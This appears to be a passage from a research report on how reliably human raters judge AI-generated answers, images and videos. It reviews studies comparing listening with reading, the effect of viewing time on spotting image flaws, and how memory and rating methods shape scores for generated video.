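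In the other case, listeners reacted more strongly to the flaw, a stretch of invented dialogue at the end of a sensible film recommendation. Readers scored the two answers 68 and 66, but listeners gave the flawed one 34 and its rival 75. Unlike readers, listeners cannot skip the dialogue to reach the end. So neither medium is always better at exposing flaws. These two cases were picked for being extreme, however, and cannot show how common either pattern is.

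The reliability figures also overstate how well raters in both groups agree on the better answer in a pair, because they are based on scores for all 200 answers. Suppose one prompt produced answers that deserve 90 and 88, and another produced answers that deserve 50 and 52. Raters will agree that the first two are far better than the last two, which raises the intraclass correlation, but their choices within each pair will be close to chance.

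### How much of the disagreement is noise

Even two panels with identical tastes will choose different winners in some close pairs, since each panel's average contains chance error. If their reliabilities are R₁ and R₂ and the scores and errors follow a normal curve, the share of pairs on which they should agree is

½ + arcsin(√(R₁ × R₂)) / π

This is 100% for perfectly reliable panels and 50% for panels that answer at random. Reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.74 give 78%. But choices within pairs are less reliable than scores, so 78% is too high a benchmark.

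Two other figures allow better estimates. An earlier version of the paper measures agreement on the choices themselves with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, and reports 0.157 for listeners and 0.217 for readers. If these are treated as the reliability of one rater, panels of nine would reach 0.63 and 0.71, and a listening panel and a reading panel should agree on 73% of pairs. Broukhim and colleagues also split panels in half and found that the two halves chose the same winner for only 54% of pairs in text and 56% in audio. This check seems to cover just 30 prompts, on which raters agreed unusually little. Scaled up to whole panels, its results imply that listeners and readers would agree on about 59% of pairs.

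So even if the medium made no difference, the groups would have picked different winners for between 27 and 41 of the 100 prompts. They picked different winners for 47, and with so few prompts that number could easily be ten higher or lower. Noise therefore probably accounts for more than half of the disagreement, and if the higher estimate is right, it could account for nearly all of it.

There are reasons to think some of it is real. A rough calculation from the scatter in individual scores suggests that chance alone would produce a largest swing of around 35 to 40 points among 100 prompts, but the swing for the fish answers was 67. The study's statistical model, which allows for chance error, also fitted the scores substantially better when the effect of the medium could vary from prompt to prompt. Noise alone would lead the groups to choose different winners at most half the time, but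 they did so 68% of the time for the 40 prompts that make sense only in the light of the previous message, compared with 35% for the other 60. For those 40 prompts, listeners had to connect a spoken answer with a conversation they had read, which may have changed what they noticed. With so few prompts, though, the excess over 50% could still be luck.

The disagreement fell as preferences grew stronger, as expected under either explanation. Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits raters, had the same difficulty with close choices between AI models, which they could not predict from any feature of the answers or the raters. They note that only a test–retest study, which they had not run, could separate a real signal from raters' inconsistency. For Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, that would mean asking the same listeners and readers to judge the same pairs again some weeks later.

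### Answers written for readers

This experiment used a synthetic voice to read aloud answers that models had written for readers. Listeners may therefore have disliked what they heard partly because it was in a written style that people seldom use when speaking.

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had people either read or listen to 80 answers from GPT-4, with three raters for each, and score them from 0 to 2. Listeners gave lower scores than readers for length (1.44 against 1.70), amount of information (1.59 against 1.72) and ease of understanding (1.77 against 1.84). Most complaints were that answers were too long or contained too much information.

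Scores for correctness were almost the same, at 1.99 from listeners and 1.97 from readers. This is weak evidence that people judge accuracy equally well in both media, because nearly every answer received full marks, leaving too few errors for the survey to show whether listeners miss more of them.

Cho and colleagues then collected 20,000 comparisons from people who only listened, and used them to train two small language models. When this training was combined with instructions based on advice for radio presenters, listeners rated the new answers as good as or better than the original models' answers about three quarters of the time. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the same approach in Japanese. The best combination of training and instructions raised a model's score on a benchmark for spoken answers from 2.91 to 3.44,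 but preference training lowered scores on a text benchmark from 3.97 to 3.78. Training on judgments from one medium may therefore make a model slightly worse in the other.

### Judging translations by ear

Raters can check a translation against a trusted version, but they have no agreed standard for the quality of a chatbot's answer. In *Audio-based Crowd-sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), people scored English translations of German texts from 0 to 100 for how well they expressed the meaning of a reference translation. Everyone read the reference, but one group read the translation being scored and the other heard a synthetic voice read it. The translations came from nine machine systems and one human translator.

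Readers and listeners ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the system that came first with readers came fourth with listeners, and the one that came sixth with readers came second with listeners. Both groups put the human translator last, which is a reason to doubt the raters' judgment. Haq and colleagues cite earlier evidence that crowd workers prefer literal translations and penalise human ones that depart from the reference. Only about a fifth of the workers in each medium passed the quality checks.

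In Haq and colleagues' study, 23 of the 45 possible pairs of systems differed significantly when heard and 21 when read. The listeners also supplied 14% more judgments, which makes significant differences easier to find. These results hardly support the study's conclusion that listeners are substantially better at detecting differences between systems.

Their repeat of the listening test is more informative, because the two listening runs correlated weakly, and only slightly more than listening did with reading. Much of the apparent difference between the media was therefore noise, as it probably was for the chatbot answers. The researchers did not repeat the reading test or measure agreement between raters, so they cannot say which medium is more reliable.

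### Errors that people miss when listening

None of these experiments counted how many known errors people caught, but a psychological study comes closer. In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, Geipel and Keysar (2022) gave 89 people 30 trivia questions, half in writing and half spoken. A third of the questions contained a false assumption. One asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though in the Bible it was Noah. Participants knew that some questions might be faulty and could press a button marked "Wrong".

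Participants caught 53% of the faulty questions when reading and 43% when listening, and wrongly rejected 3% and 4% of the valid ones. Taking these averages as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d' of about 1.96 for reading and 1.57 for listening, with almost the same response bias. Listeners were therefore worse at telling faulty questions from valid ones, not just more reluctant to object. They answered the valid questions as well as readers did, so they had understood the speech.

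The gap appeared only in people who listened first. Those who read first did about as well when they later listened, perhaps because reading had made them more careful.

In a later experiment with 386 people, Geipel and Keysar tested whether the difference arose because listeners can't go back over what they heard. They used riddles with a tempting wrong answer, such as "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" People solved 54% of the riddles when they saw the whole text, 47% when they saw it one phrase at a time and couldn't go back, and 37% when they heard it. On easy questions, all three groups were right about 90% of the time.

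The drop from 54% to 47% fits the view that sequential media strain memory. Geipel and Keysar attribute the remaining ten points to sound itself, and argue that people rely more on intuition when they listen. But the phrase-by-phrase readers could stop to think after each phrase, while the recording continued at the speaker's pace, so some of the ten points may come from listeners having less time to think. The equal scores on easy questions support the third view, that what has to be checked matters most, though the medium matters once a question is deceptive.

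A trivia question is one sentence long, and these listeners could not replay it after moving on. It is unknown whether raters of a chatbot's answers would show the same gap.

### An experiment with planted errors

The missing experiment would repeat Broukhim and colleagues' design with errors added deliberately. Researchers would insert one known error into half of a set of expert-checked answers. Some errors would be local, such as a wrong date, and others delocalised, such as an ending that contradicts the beginning. Raters would score each answer and flag any error they noticed, so that the researchers could calculate sensitivity and response bias separately for each medium.

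A study of this question would need at least three groups: one that reads normally, one that listens, and one that reads text that appears and vanishes at the speed of the recording. The third group would separate the effect of sound from the effect of pace, which Geipel and Keysar's experiment did not do. Some answers should be written to be heard and recorded in several voices, and some raters should repeat the task later to measure how much their own judgments vary.

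If judgments were independent, such a study would need about 390 judgments of flawed answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 53% and 43%. Judgments by the same person are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Broukhim and colleagues had 46 listeners judge 920 pairs, and a study only two or three times that size could probably detect a ten-point gap if there is one.

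## How much more time helps a rater judge an image

A still image has no playing time, and a person can usually say what it shows after one glance. Whether it is quicker to check than outputs in other media depends on what that glance misses and how many more seconds a rater needs to find it.

### What a glance delivers

Psychologists call the meaning a person takes from a scene in a single glance its *gist*. Owens, Chaparro and Palmer (2019), in *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation*, describe it as a few objects, their layout and a label for the kind of scene. People can get the gist of a picture even when it is blurred, partly covered or missing its colour. A blur that hides a sixth finger may leave the gist intact, so a rater who has only the gist can't tell whether the finger is there.

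Experimenters test how quickly people can grasp the gist of a picture by showing them a rapid stream of pictures. In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) showed 32 people streams of six unfamiliar photographs, each lasting 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds. Half the people read a short description, such as "bear catching fish", before the stream, and the rest read it afterward. All participants then said whether any photograph had matched the description, and in a quarter of the trials none had.

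People did better than chance at every duration, even when they learned what to look for only after seeing the pictures. In *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 36 people, who always saw the description first and then saw pictures for 13, 40, 80 or 160 milliseconds. At 13 milliseconds, sensitivity (d') was about 0.5, which means an unbiased viewer would be right 60% of the time. Sensitivity rose as the pictures stayed longer.

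Potter and colleagues also tested how much detail people remembered. They showed two photographs that both fitted the description and asked which had been in the stream. People who had reported a match chose correctly 73% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Some of their reports will have been lucky guesses, but people often seem to have known that a bear was catching a fish without being able to tell that photograph from a similar one.

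The next photograph makes the task hard. A picture shown for 20 milliseconds is easy to see if a blank screen follows, because the brain keeps processing it. On one account, signals travel forward from the brain areas that register simple features to those that recognise objects. The later areas then send signals back, so the brain can compare its first interpretation with the detail. Potter and colleagues cite an estimate that this round trip takes at least 50 milliseconds. When each picture lasts 13 milliseconds, the early areas start processing the next photograph before the signals return.

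Researchers dispute whether 13 milliseconds is enough to grasp the gist of an image. Sörensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which geometric patterns and textures replaced the other photographs in the stream, and people could no longer find the match at that speed. Ordinary photographs may therefore interrupt processing only weakly, which would give people more than 13 milliseconds to process each image. Either way, people grasp the gist in far less than a second, so a rater who has several seconds will seldom miss it for lack of time.

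### Why small flaws take longer to find

People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, so they examine a picture in a series of pauses, called *fixations*. Owens and colleagues put the average fixation at 200 to 250 milliseconds, and people make three or four a second. Looking for a small detail in this way is called *visual search*.

Mary Potter told MIT News that understanding an image quickly lets the brain work out where the eyes should go next. This makes the search efficient if the flaw is where the viewer expects trouble, but it can steer the eyes away from a flaw elsewhere. Owens and colleagues describe "banner blindness", in which people ignore the parts of a web page where they expect advertisements, even if they know those parts may contain useful information.

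Suppose an image has 40 places where a small flaw could be, and a viewer checks three a second without repeating any. She needs about seven seconds on average to find a single flaw, but more than 13 to establish that there is none. Real viewers skip some places and return to others, but the example shows why it should take longer to establish that an image has no flaws than to find one. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports such a difference among 1,664 people who judged portraits, whose correct "AI" answers were faster than their correct "real" answers.

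Finding one flaw in an image can also make a viewer more likely to miss a second, an effect radiologists call *satisfaction of search*. Despite the name, doctors who have found one abnormality in a scan sometimes keep looking and still miss another, so extra time won't always help. This evidence comes from medical images, and raters of AI-generated pictures may behave differently. If they do the same, the missed flaws matter mainly when a developer wants to know everything that is wrong with an image. A rater who only has to accept or reject an image can reject it for one serious flaw.

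### Measuring image generators in milliseconds

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) tested image generators by measuring how long people needed to see a picture to tell whether it was generated or a photograph. The researchers reasoned that people would need more time when the generator was better. Each person saw one face at a time, initially for 500 milliseconds, followed by four distorted images that interrupted their processing of the face. The exposure time decreased after correct answers and increased after mistakes, staying between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. This procedure was meant to settle on the exposure time at which the person answered correctly 75% of the time.

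People needed about the test's minimum of 100 milliseconds to judge small, low-resolution faces from two weak generators, and 439 milliseconds for StyleGAN, the best generator at the time. In a shorter version of the test, other people judged 100 images without a time limit, and the researchers counted their errors. This version took each person 10 minutes instead of 60 and ranked the generators in much the same order.

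However, the two versions gave very different results for StyleGAN. People with unlimited time were wrong about 50.7% of the images, no better than guessing, while people in the timed version could apparently tell most real images from generated ones in under half a second. Extra time is unlikely to have made the task harder. The timed group judged 450 images and were told after each one whether they were right, so they may have learned what to look for. If so, the threshold in milliseconds depended on the viewers' training as well as on the images.

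*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) lists difficulty scaling up as a major drawback of human tests like HYPE. HYPE's thresholds are now mainly of historical interest because they describe generators from 2019.

### What extra seconds add

Raters usually choose how long to look, which makes the value of extra time hard to measure. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on pictures of men and women, with the AI-generated ones picked for realism. Average accuracy was 54%, and slower answers were more often right. But careful people may look longer and also judge better, so the result does not show that hurried people would improve by slowing down.

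*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by setting the viewing time at random. In the main phase of the experiment, from February to June 2024, 37,568 visitors to a website gave 539,749 answers about 599 pictures of people. The pictures were 149 photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After a visitor's first five images, the website showed each image for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or without a limit.

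| Time on screen | Approximate number of fixations | AI images identified | Photographs identified | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3–4 | 72% | 72% | 1.17 |
| 5 seconds | 15–20 | 77% | 77% | 1.48 |
| 10 seconds | 30–40 | 80% | about 77% | 1.58 |
| 20 seconds | 60–80 | 82% | about 77% | 1.65 |

The d' values are calculated from the percentages, assuming that accuracy for photographs stayed at 77% after levelling off at five seconds. Increasing the viewing time from one second to five raised d' by 0.31, and increasing it from five to 20 raised it by only 0.17 more. Accuracy on AI images did not rise above 82% when the time limit was removed, but visitors with no limit may not have looked for more than 20 seconds.

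Extra time made a much larger difference for some pictures. Visitors recognised one AI image as AI-generated 27% of the time after one second and 70% after twenty. The share of AI images on which they did no better than guessing fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty, and stayed at 17% with no time limit.

Kamali and colleagues also labelled the flaws in 218 of the harder images to see which ones people noticed. Most were of three kinds: *anatomical*, such as malformed hands; *stylistic*, such as waxy skin; and *functional*, meaning objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. After one second, accuracy was 59% for images with anatomical flaws, 60% for stylistic and 55% for functional. Unlimited time improved accuracy by 18% for functional flaws and 11% for the other two. If these are relative increases, accuracy rose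 to about 65 to 67% for all three kinds.

Visual search would predict this, because a functional flaw is often in an object at the edge of the scene, which people look at late. Of the comments explaining why an image looked AI-generated, 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional flaws, although the researchers had found functional flaws in 59% of the images they labelled and anatomical ones in 51%. The comparison is rough because a language model sorted the comments and because the comments also covered easier images.

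The experiment is limited evidence about raters. Visitors learned the right answer after every image, and they could recognise an AI image from its glossy look without finding a particular flaw. The researchers also chose the 450 images from more than 3,000. When they later generated 482 new images from some of the same prompts, without selecting the best, 84% were easier to recognise than the chosen ones. A rater who checks everything a generator produces will see mostly unselected images. Selection may also help explain why the people in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* were right 85% of the time about portraits from mid-2025 models, while Pavão's participants were close to chance.

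More time is also of limited use to people who don't know what to look for. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) describes an experiment in which analysts could study each image for as long as they wanted, and training still made them better at telling real images from AI-generated ones.

### How long paid raters look

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on programs that turn text into images. Only 20 used human raters. Of those, four stated how many ratings each image received, and none reported how much the raters agreed.

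The researchers then tested their own procedure, in which three raters scored each image from 1 to 5 for how real it looked and how well it matched its description. They tried four groups of raters with different entry requirements. In the fastest group, a rater typically submitted an answer every 12 seconds, and agreement on realism (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.11. In the slowest group, a rater typically submitted one every 25 seconds, and agreement was 0.53. The fastest group scored photographs 0.97 points higher than AI images for realism, compared with 1.93 points higher in the slowest group.

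Haste probably explains some of this difference, but Amazon had also certified the workers in the slow group for good performance. In a separate comparison, more specific wording raised agreement on realism from 0.18 to 0.39. The researchers replaced "rate the quality of the image" with a question about whether the image looked like a real photograph or an AI-generated one, and gave each score a precise label.

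In the main study, raters earned five cents an image and typically took 18 seconds on each, which works out to about $10 an hour. A rater who spent half as long on each image would have earned twice as much per hour. The 18 seconds included reading the description and answering two questions, so raters spent less than that looking at the image.

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues had raters score each image, click on every part that looked implausible or did not match the prompt, and mark the words in the prompt that the image got wrong. Three raters did this for each of 18,000 images. Only about 10% of the images were free of implausible details. Asking for every flaw gives raters a reason to keep looking after the first, but the researchers did not test whether raters found more as a result.

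The way developers combine the marks also matters. Liang and colleagues averaged the clicks and used a majority vote for the words. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of finding a small flaw, independently of the others. At least one of three raters will find it 78% of the time, but a majority will find it only 35% of the time. A developer who acts on every mark catches more flaws but also gets more false alarms. If each rater has a 5% chance of wrongly marking a flawless part of the image, at least one of the three will do so 14% of the time.

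When raters give only an overall preference, extra time may change little. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on six qualities and say which was better overall. The overall choice was closely related to how attractive the images were, but only weakly to whether they contained the objects the prompt asked for. The weak relationship may be partly because both images in a pair often contained the right objects. But people also judge attractiveness very quickly. Owens and colleagues cite experiments in which ratings of the look of web pages were almost as consistent after 50 milliseconds as after unlimited viewing. If the same is true of generated images, a rater may have settled on a favourite before checking either image against the prompt.

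### One image with three flaws

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a teacher in a classroom, pointing to a map of Australia that marks the capital. The image shows her in a kitchen, her hand has six fingers, and the map marks Sydney instead of Canberra. The evidence above suggests roughly which of these errors a rater would notice.

| Flaw | What the rater has to do | Likely result after 1 second | Likely result after 20 seconds |
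|---|---|---|---|
| The scene is a kitchen | Know the request and take in the scene | Noticed | Noticed |
| The hand has six fingers | Look at the hand closely enough to count | Often missed | Usually noticed |
| The map marks Sydney as the capital | Find the label, read it and know that it is wrong | Nearly always missed | Missed by anyone who thinks Sydney is the capital |

The kitchen is an error in the image's gist. A rater who misses it has probably not read the request or has forgotten it, and would gain more from seeing the request again than from extra time. Extra time helps most with errors that raters have to search for, such as the sixth finger, though a larger picture or an instruction to check the hands could have the same effect in fewer seconds.

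To check the label, a rater has to find it and know whether it is correct. Extra time helps her find and read it, but she won't learn that Australia's capital is Canberra by studying the image for longer. She needs to look it up. Adding raters may not help much either, because many people make the same mistake about the capital.

All three flaws are in the same still image, which supports the view that what has to be checked matters more than the medium. The medium still makes the finger easier to check, because the hand stays in view until the rater gets to it. But a rater who rejects the picture at once because of the kitchen may never look at the hand or the map. If the developer fixes only that flaw, the next version will still have the other two.

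Kamali and colleagues' results cannot confirm these predictions, because participants judged where an image came from and did not have to find a particular flaw. A direct test would plant known flaws of each kind, randomly assign viewing times, including some well beyond 20 seconds, and ask raters to mark any flaws they saw. Some images would contain one flaw and others two, to test whether finding the first makes raters miss the second. Without such measurements, a developer whose raters spend 18 seconds on an image cannot tell whether they miss a tenth of the malformed hands or half of them.

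## Whether viewers can judge a whole video from what they remember

A rater can keep looking at a still image while she decides on a score, but she usually scores a video after it has ended. Her score then depends on which moments she noticed, which of those she still remembers, and how much weight she gives each one.

### How moments become a verdict

When viewers judge a whole video from memory, a fault may not count in proportion to how long it lasted. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had 32 people watch pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths, report their feelings from moment to moment, and rate each clip as a whole when it ended. The length of a clip made little difference to its overall rating. People seemed to average a few snapshots, mainly the most intense moment and the last one. This tendency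 to disregard how long an experience lasted is called *duration neglect*. In a second experiment, it was stronger in people who ranked the clips from memory than in those who knew about the ranking beforehand.

These people rated pleasure and disgust, and a rater checking for faults may combine moments differently. But studies of picture quality give some support for a similar pattern. Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, cite an experiment that found a small recency effect, with viewers of 30-second clips giving the last ten seconds 10% more weight than the first ten. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MotionInsight*, cite earlier work for the claim that people often judge a video by its most severe local fault.

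Giving extra weight to the worst moment can be useful in oversight. The ten-minute plug video is dangerous even if the wrong terminal appears for only one second, and a rater who averaged over the whole video would hardly mark it down. Giving extra weight to the end has no such benefit, because the mistake is just as dangerous at the start.

### Faults in plain view

Viewers can also miss a fault that is on screen. *Change blindness* is the failure to notice a change from one view to the next. In *Failure to Detect Changes to Attended Objects in Motion Pictures* (1997), Levin and Simons showed people short films in which an actor got up to answer a telephone. The camera angle then changed, and a different actor picked it up. About two thirds of viewers did not report the switch, although the actor was the only person in the scene. In another of their films, viewers who knew that objects would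 change between shots still noticed only about two of nine changes. AI-generated videos can have the same kind of fault, such as a jacket that changes colour between shots.

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on something else. For *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked 192 people to watch a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for about five seconds. Afterwards, 46% of viewers said they had noticed nothing unusual. A rater concentrating on whether a speaker's lips match the words may likewise miss a cup that vanishes from the table.

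Raters of AI output expect faults, so they may do better than these viewers. But watching a video again won't necessarily help a rater who focuses on the lips both times. She may need a different question to answer, such as whether every object stays in the scene.

### How television engineers shortened the task

Engineers who test television pictures have mostly avoided the problem of memory by using short clips. Mercer Moss and colleagues note that the ITU recommends ten-second sequences, and that most public collections of test videos use clips of 8 to 12 seconds.

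The researchers also tested shorter clips. They had 24 postgraduate students compare originals with compressed or blurred versions, in clips of 1.5 to 10 seconds. Accuracy rose steadily with clip length up to about seven seconds. Students did significantly worse with 1.5-second clips than with clips of five seconds or more, and the researchers recommend five seconds as a compromise. With five seconds for voting, a trial with two five-second clips takes 15 seconds, compared with 25 for two 10-second clips.

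This result applies to faults that run through a whole clip, as compression and blur did here, because any five seconds are then a fair sample. A shorter clip may leave out a fault that lasts half a second.

In an experiment that Mercer Moss and colleagues cite, by contrast, viewers gave higher scores to clips of one to four minutes than to clips of 10 to 30 seconds. The difference was largest for clips with the best picture quality. The experimenters suggested that people who watch for longer become absorbed in the content and less critical of the picture.

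ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (BT.500-15, 2023) recommends sessions of no more than half an hour. The first session opens with about five "dummy presentations", which let viewers' opinions settle and do not count towards the results. Later sessions need about three. The clips come in random order, and experimenters should balance the order of the test conditions so that tiredness does not favour any of them. They can also repeat some clips in different sessions to check viewers' consistency. A test normally needs at least 15 viewers, and experimenters should label a smaller one "informal".

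These rules suit short clips much better than long ones. If each vote takes five seconds, half an hour is enough for 72 pairs of ten-second clips but only 14 two-minute videos, the first five of which would be dummies.

BT.500 also has a rule for excluding erratic viewers. It counts how often a viewer's score for a clip is far above or far below the average, usually by at least two standard deviations. The rule excludes a viewer if more than 5% of their scores are this extreme and the extreme scores are split fairly evenly between high and low. For example, a viewer who scores 100 clips would be excluded for four extremely high scores and three extremely low ones, but not for seven extremely low ones. This protects viewers who consistently notice faults that others miss.

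### Rating with a slider

Viewers can also rate a video while it plays by moving a slider as the quality changes. BT.500 calls this method single stimulus continuous quality evaluation. A computer typically records the slider's position twice a second, so viewers do not have to remember the beginning of the video when it ends.

However, viewers take time to adjust a rating slider when the quality of a video changes. In *Analysis of Temporal Effects in Quality Assessment of High Definition Video* (2012), Slanina, Kratochvíl and colleagues had 15 students rate a series of clips lasting 6 to 13 seconds, with sudden changes in quality from one clip to the next. On average, the students did nothing for about a second, then took about five seconds to move the slider up or six to move it down, so some clips ended soon after the ratings had settled.

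The students' settled ratings also correlated at only 0.25 with a standard technical measure of picture quality, for which published correlations are usually 0.7 to 0.8. Slanina and colleagues suspected that viewers with a slider report whether the picture has just become better or worse, instead of how good it is.

Mercer Moss and colleagues cite a study in which the slider's position came to match viewers' final scores closely after about six seconds. They take this as a sign that viewers settle on a verdict by then, but the viewers may have decided sooner, since Slanina and colleagues' students also needed about six seconds to move the slider.

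### When viewers may watch again

The October 2023 edition of ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (P.910) covers video on televisions, computers and other devices. It treats sessions with short clips separately from sessions with long ones.

P.910's guidance on replaying depends on the method. It accepts more than one playing when viewers compare a processed clip with the original, but lists a "watch again" button among "controversial changes". It also includes SAMVIQ, the nearest video equivalent of the MUSHRA listening test. In SAMVIQ, viewers can replay the original and several processed versions as often as they like. Mercer Moss and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAMVIQ was more accurate than showing each clip once to the same number of people, although it took longer.

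People at home usually watch a video once, so a test of what ordinary viewers notice should perhaps allow only one viewing. But a rater checking a video for dangerous mistakes has no reason to watch it only once.

### How people rate generated video

Researchers studying AI-generated video usually let raters take their time, but the videos are short. In *NarrLV* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), three trained graduate researchers judged each of 600 pairs of videos on how well they told a story, spending about three to six minutes on each video. The study is about "long" video generation, but most of the models it tested made videos of 5 to 12 seconds, so the raters spent at least 15 times as long inspecting these videos as it took to play them.

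Raters probably spent most of that time reading, thinking and rewatching. In *Verify What Matters* (2026), raters on one task had 720 seconds of footage to watch and raters on another had 480, yet both needed a similar total time. *WorldLens* (2025) reports that each annotation of a generated driving video took just over two minutes. Raters for *GenVideoLens* (2026) could replay a clip several times before answering, and experts re-examined the clips on which they disagreed.

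People rate longer videos more selectively. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025), a test of long-form video generation, had three people score a 5% sample, and only on qualities considered intuitive and reliable for people to judge. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which covers far longer footage, used a model to pick out key moments for the raters to watch.

Some researchers also limit how many videos each person rates. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), 459 people judged whether generated videos obeyed physical laws such as gravity. They rated an average of 12.6 videos each, which the researchers also describe as a cap. By their count, raters for an earlier test, VideoPhy-2, judged about 1,700 each.

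The PhyGround study had no comparison group with a heavier workload, so it does not show that the light workload improved people's judgments. Even with about a dozen videos each, many raters were careless. Lin and colleagues excluded 107 of the 459 raters, mostly for giving the same or nearly the same score to everything. Other warning signs included ratings from people who had never played the videos. But raters spent longest on the videos they disagreed about most, which suggests that they did not generally rush the difficult ones.

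When Lin and colleagues split the remaining raters at random into two halves, both halves ranked the eight video generators in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.93. This agreement is reassuring for a developer who wants to know which generator is better, but it is much weaker evidence that one rater's approval of a particular video is sound, because errors on individual videos can cancel out over hundreds of them.

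### Whether raters agree less about physics

Several studies measured agreement separately for different qualities of the same videos.

| Study | Measure of agreement | Physical plausibility | Other qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pothiraj and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.54 | Objects 0.59, actions 0.64 |
| Pothiraj and colleagues | ICC for the average of three raters | 0.77 | Objects 0.89, actions 0.88 |
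| *VideoScore2*, two trials | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.83 and 0.81 | Visual quality 0.92 and 0.91 |
| Lin and colleagues | Share of matching preferences, ties excluded | 74.5% | General qualities 76.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.74 | Object consistency 0.80, motion continuity 0.68 |

People often find it harder to agree on a video's physics than on its other qualities, but not always. In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the least agreement on physics, and think that people's opinions diverge once a video breaks physical laws. In *VideoScore2* (2025), people agreed less about physical consistency than about visual quality. But Lin and colleagues' figures for the two are almost the same, and Zhan and colleagues' raters agreed least about whether motion was smooth.

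The studies used different measures of agreement, which can give different values for identical ratings, so these numbers can't be used to rank the studies or to show that the raters in *VideoScore2* were the most reliable. For the same ratings, Pothiraj and colleagues' average alpha was 0.59 and their average ICC was 0.84. Most of the gap arises because alpha describes individual ratings, while this ICC describes the average of three. If one rater's reliability is 0.59, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.81 for the average of three. The choice of measure can also change which quality people agree on least. In *TimeBlind* (2026), where people checked questions about recorded videos, raw agreement was lowest for properties such as speed, but agreement corrected for chance was lowest for the logic of events.

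Chance also inflates raw agreement when raters approve nearly everything, as in the earlier example. In *CodingVBench* (2026), three people judged whether videos fulfilled a request, and 96.2% of the videos that an AI system had made by writing code passed. Two raters who each accepted 96.2% of videos at random would agree 92.7% of the time, and the actual raters agreed 92 to 96% of the time. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence that they could recognise a failure.

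Measures of agreement that correct for chance depend on how much the videos differ, because raters agree more easily when some videos are excellent and others terrible. Zhan and colleagues tested nine generators and real recordings. On their hardest prompts, the average scores of these ten sources spanned 3.4 points for object consistency, 3.0 for physical plausibility and 2.7 for motion continuity. Agreement followed the same order, so raters may have agreed least about motion continuity because the videos differed least in it, rather than because it was hardest to judge.

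Requiring raters to agree can also hide the faults that matter most for oversight. When Zhan and colleagues' three raters marked the causes of a fault, the researchers kept only the causes that all three had chosen. If each rater has the 40% chance of noticing a flaw assumed earlier for images, all three would mark a brief fault only 6% of the time, so this rule would discard nearly every fault that is easy to miss.

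### A half-second fault in a two-minute video

Suppose a hand passes through a table for half a second, twelve seconds into a two-minute generated video. A viewer would rate the normal footage 80 out of 100 and the faulty moment 20.

If the viewer's overall score is the average of every moment, the fault lowers it by a quarter of a point, to 79.75. If she averages only the worst moment and the last one, the score is 50. If she has forgotten the fault by the end, the score is 80. A developer who sees 80 cannot tell whether the video had no faults, the viewer forgot the fault, or she gave it almost no weight.

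A viewer using a slider reacts after about a second, when a brief fault is already over. Slanina and colleagues' students needed about six seconds to lower the slider fully. If the viewer moves it at that pace for only half a second, a 60-point drop is recorded as a five-point drop, slightly after the moment that caused it. If half of the viewers notice the fault, the average falls by 2.5 points. Sliders suit lasting changes, but a button for "something is wrong here" would record a brief fault better.

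The developer could instead divide the video into twelve ten-second segments and ask for a score after each. The viewer then has to remember the fault for 7.5 seconds instead of 107.5. If she again gives equal weight to the worst and last moments, she scores the second segment 50 and the others 80.

| Method | Time from the end of the fault to the verdict | Result if the viewer notices the fault | Main weakness |
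|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 107.5 seconds | Anything from 50 to 80 | Depends on memory and on how the viewer weighs moments |
| Slider | About a second to react | A dip of about five points | Too slow for brief faults |
| Score for each segment | 7.5 seconds | 50 for one segment, 80 for the rest | Can miss contradictions between segments |

The developer also has to look at the lowest segment score, because the average of all twelve is still 77.5. With five seconds for each vote, the task takes three minutes, compared with just over two for a single score. A viewer's eyes pause only about twice in half a second, and none of the methods helps if she was looking elsewhere.

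### Testing the whole against its parts

The higher scores for clips of a minute or more do not show whether people judge long videos less accurately than short ones. Viewers may have missed more faults, or they may have seen the same faults and been more forgiving. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need videos with known faults and matching copies without them.

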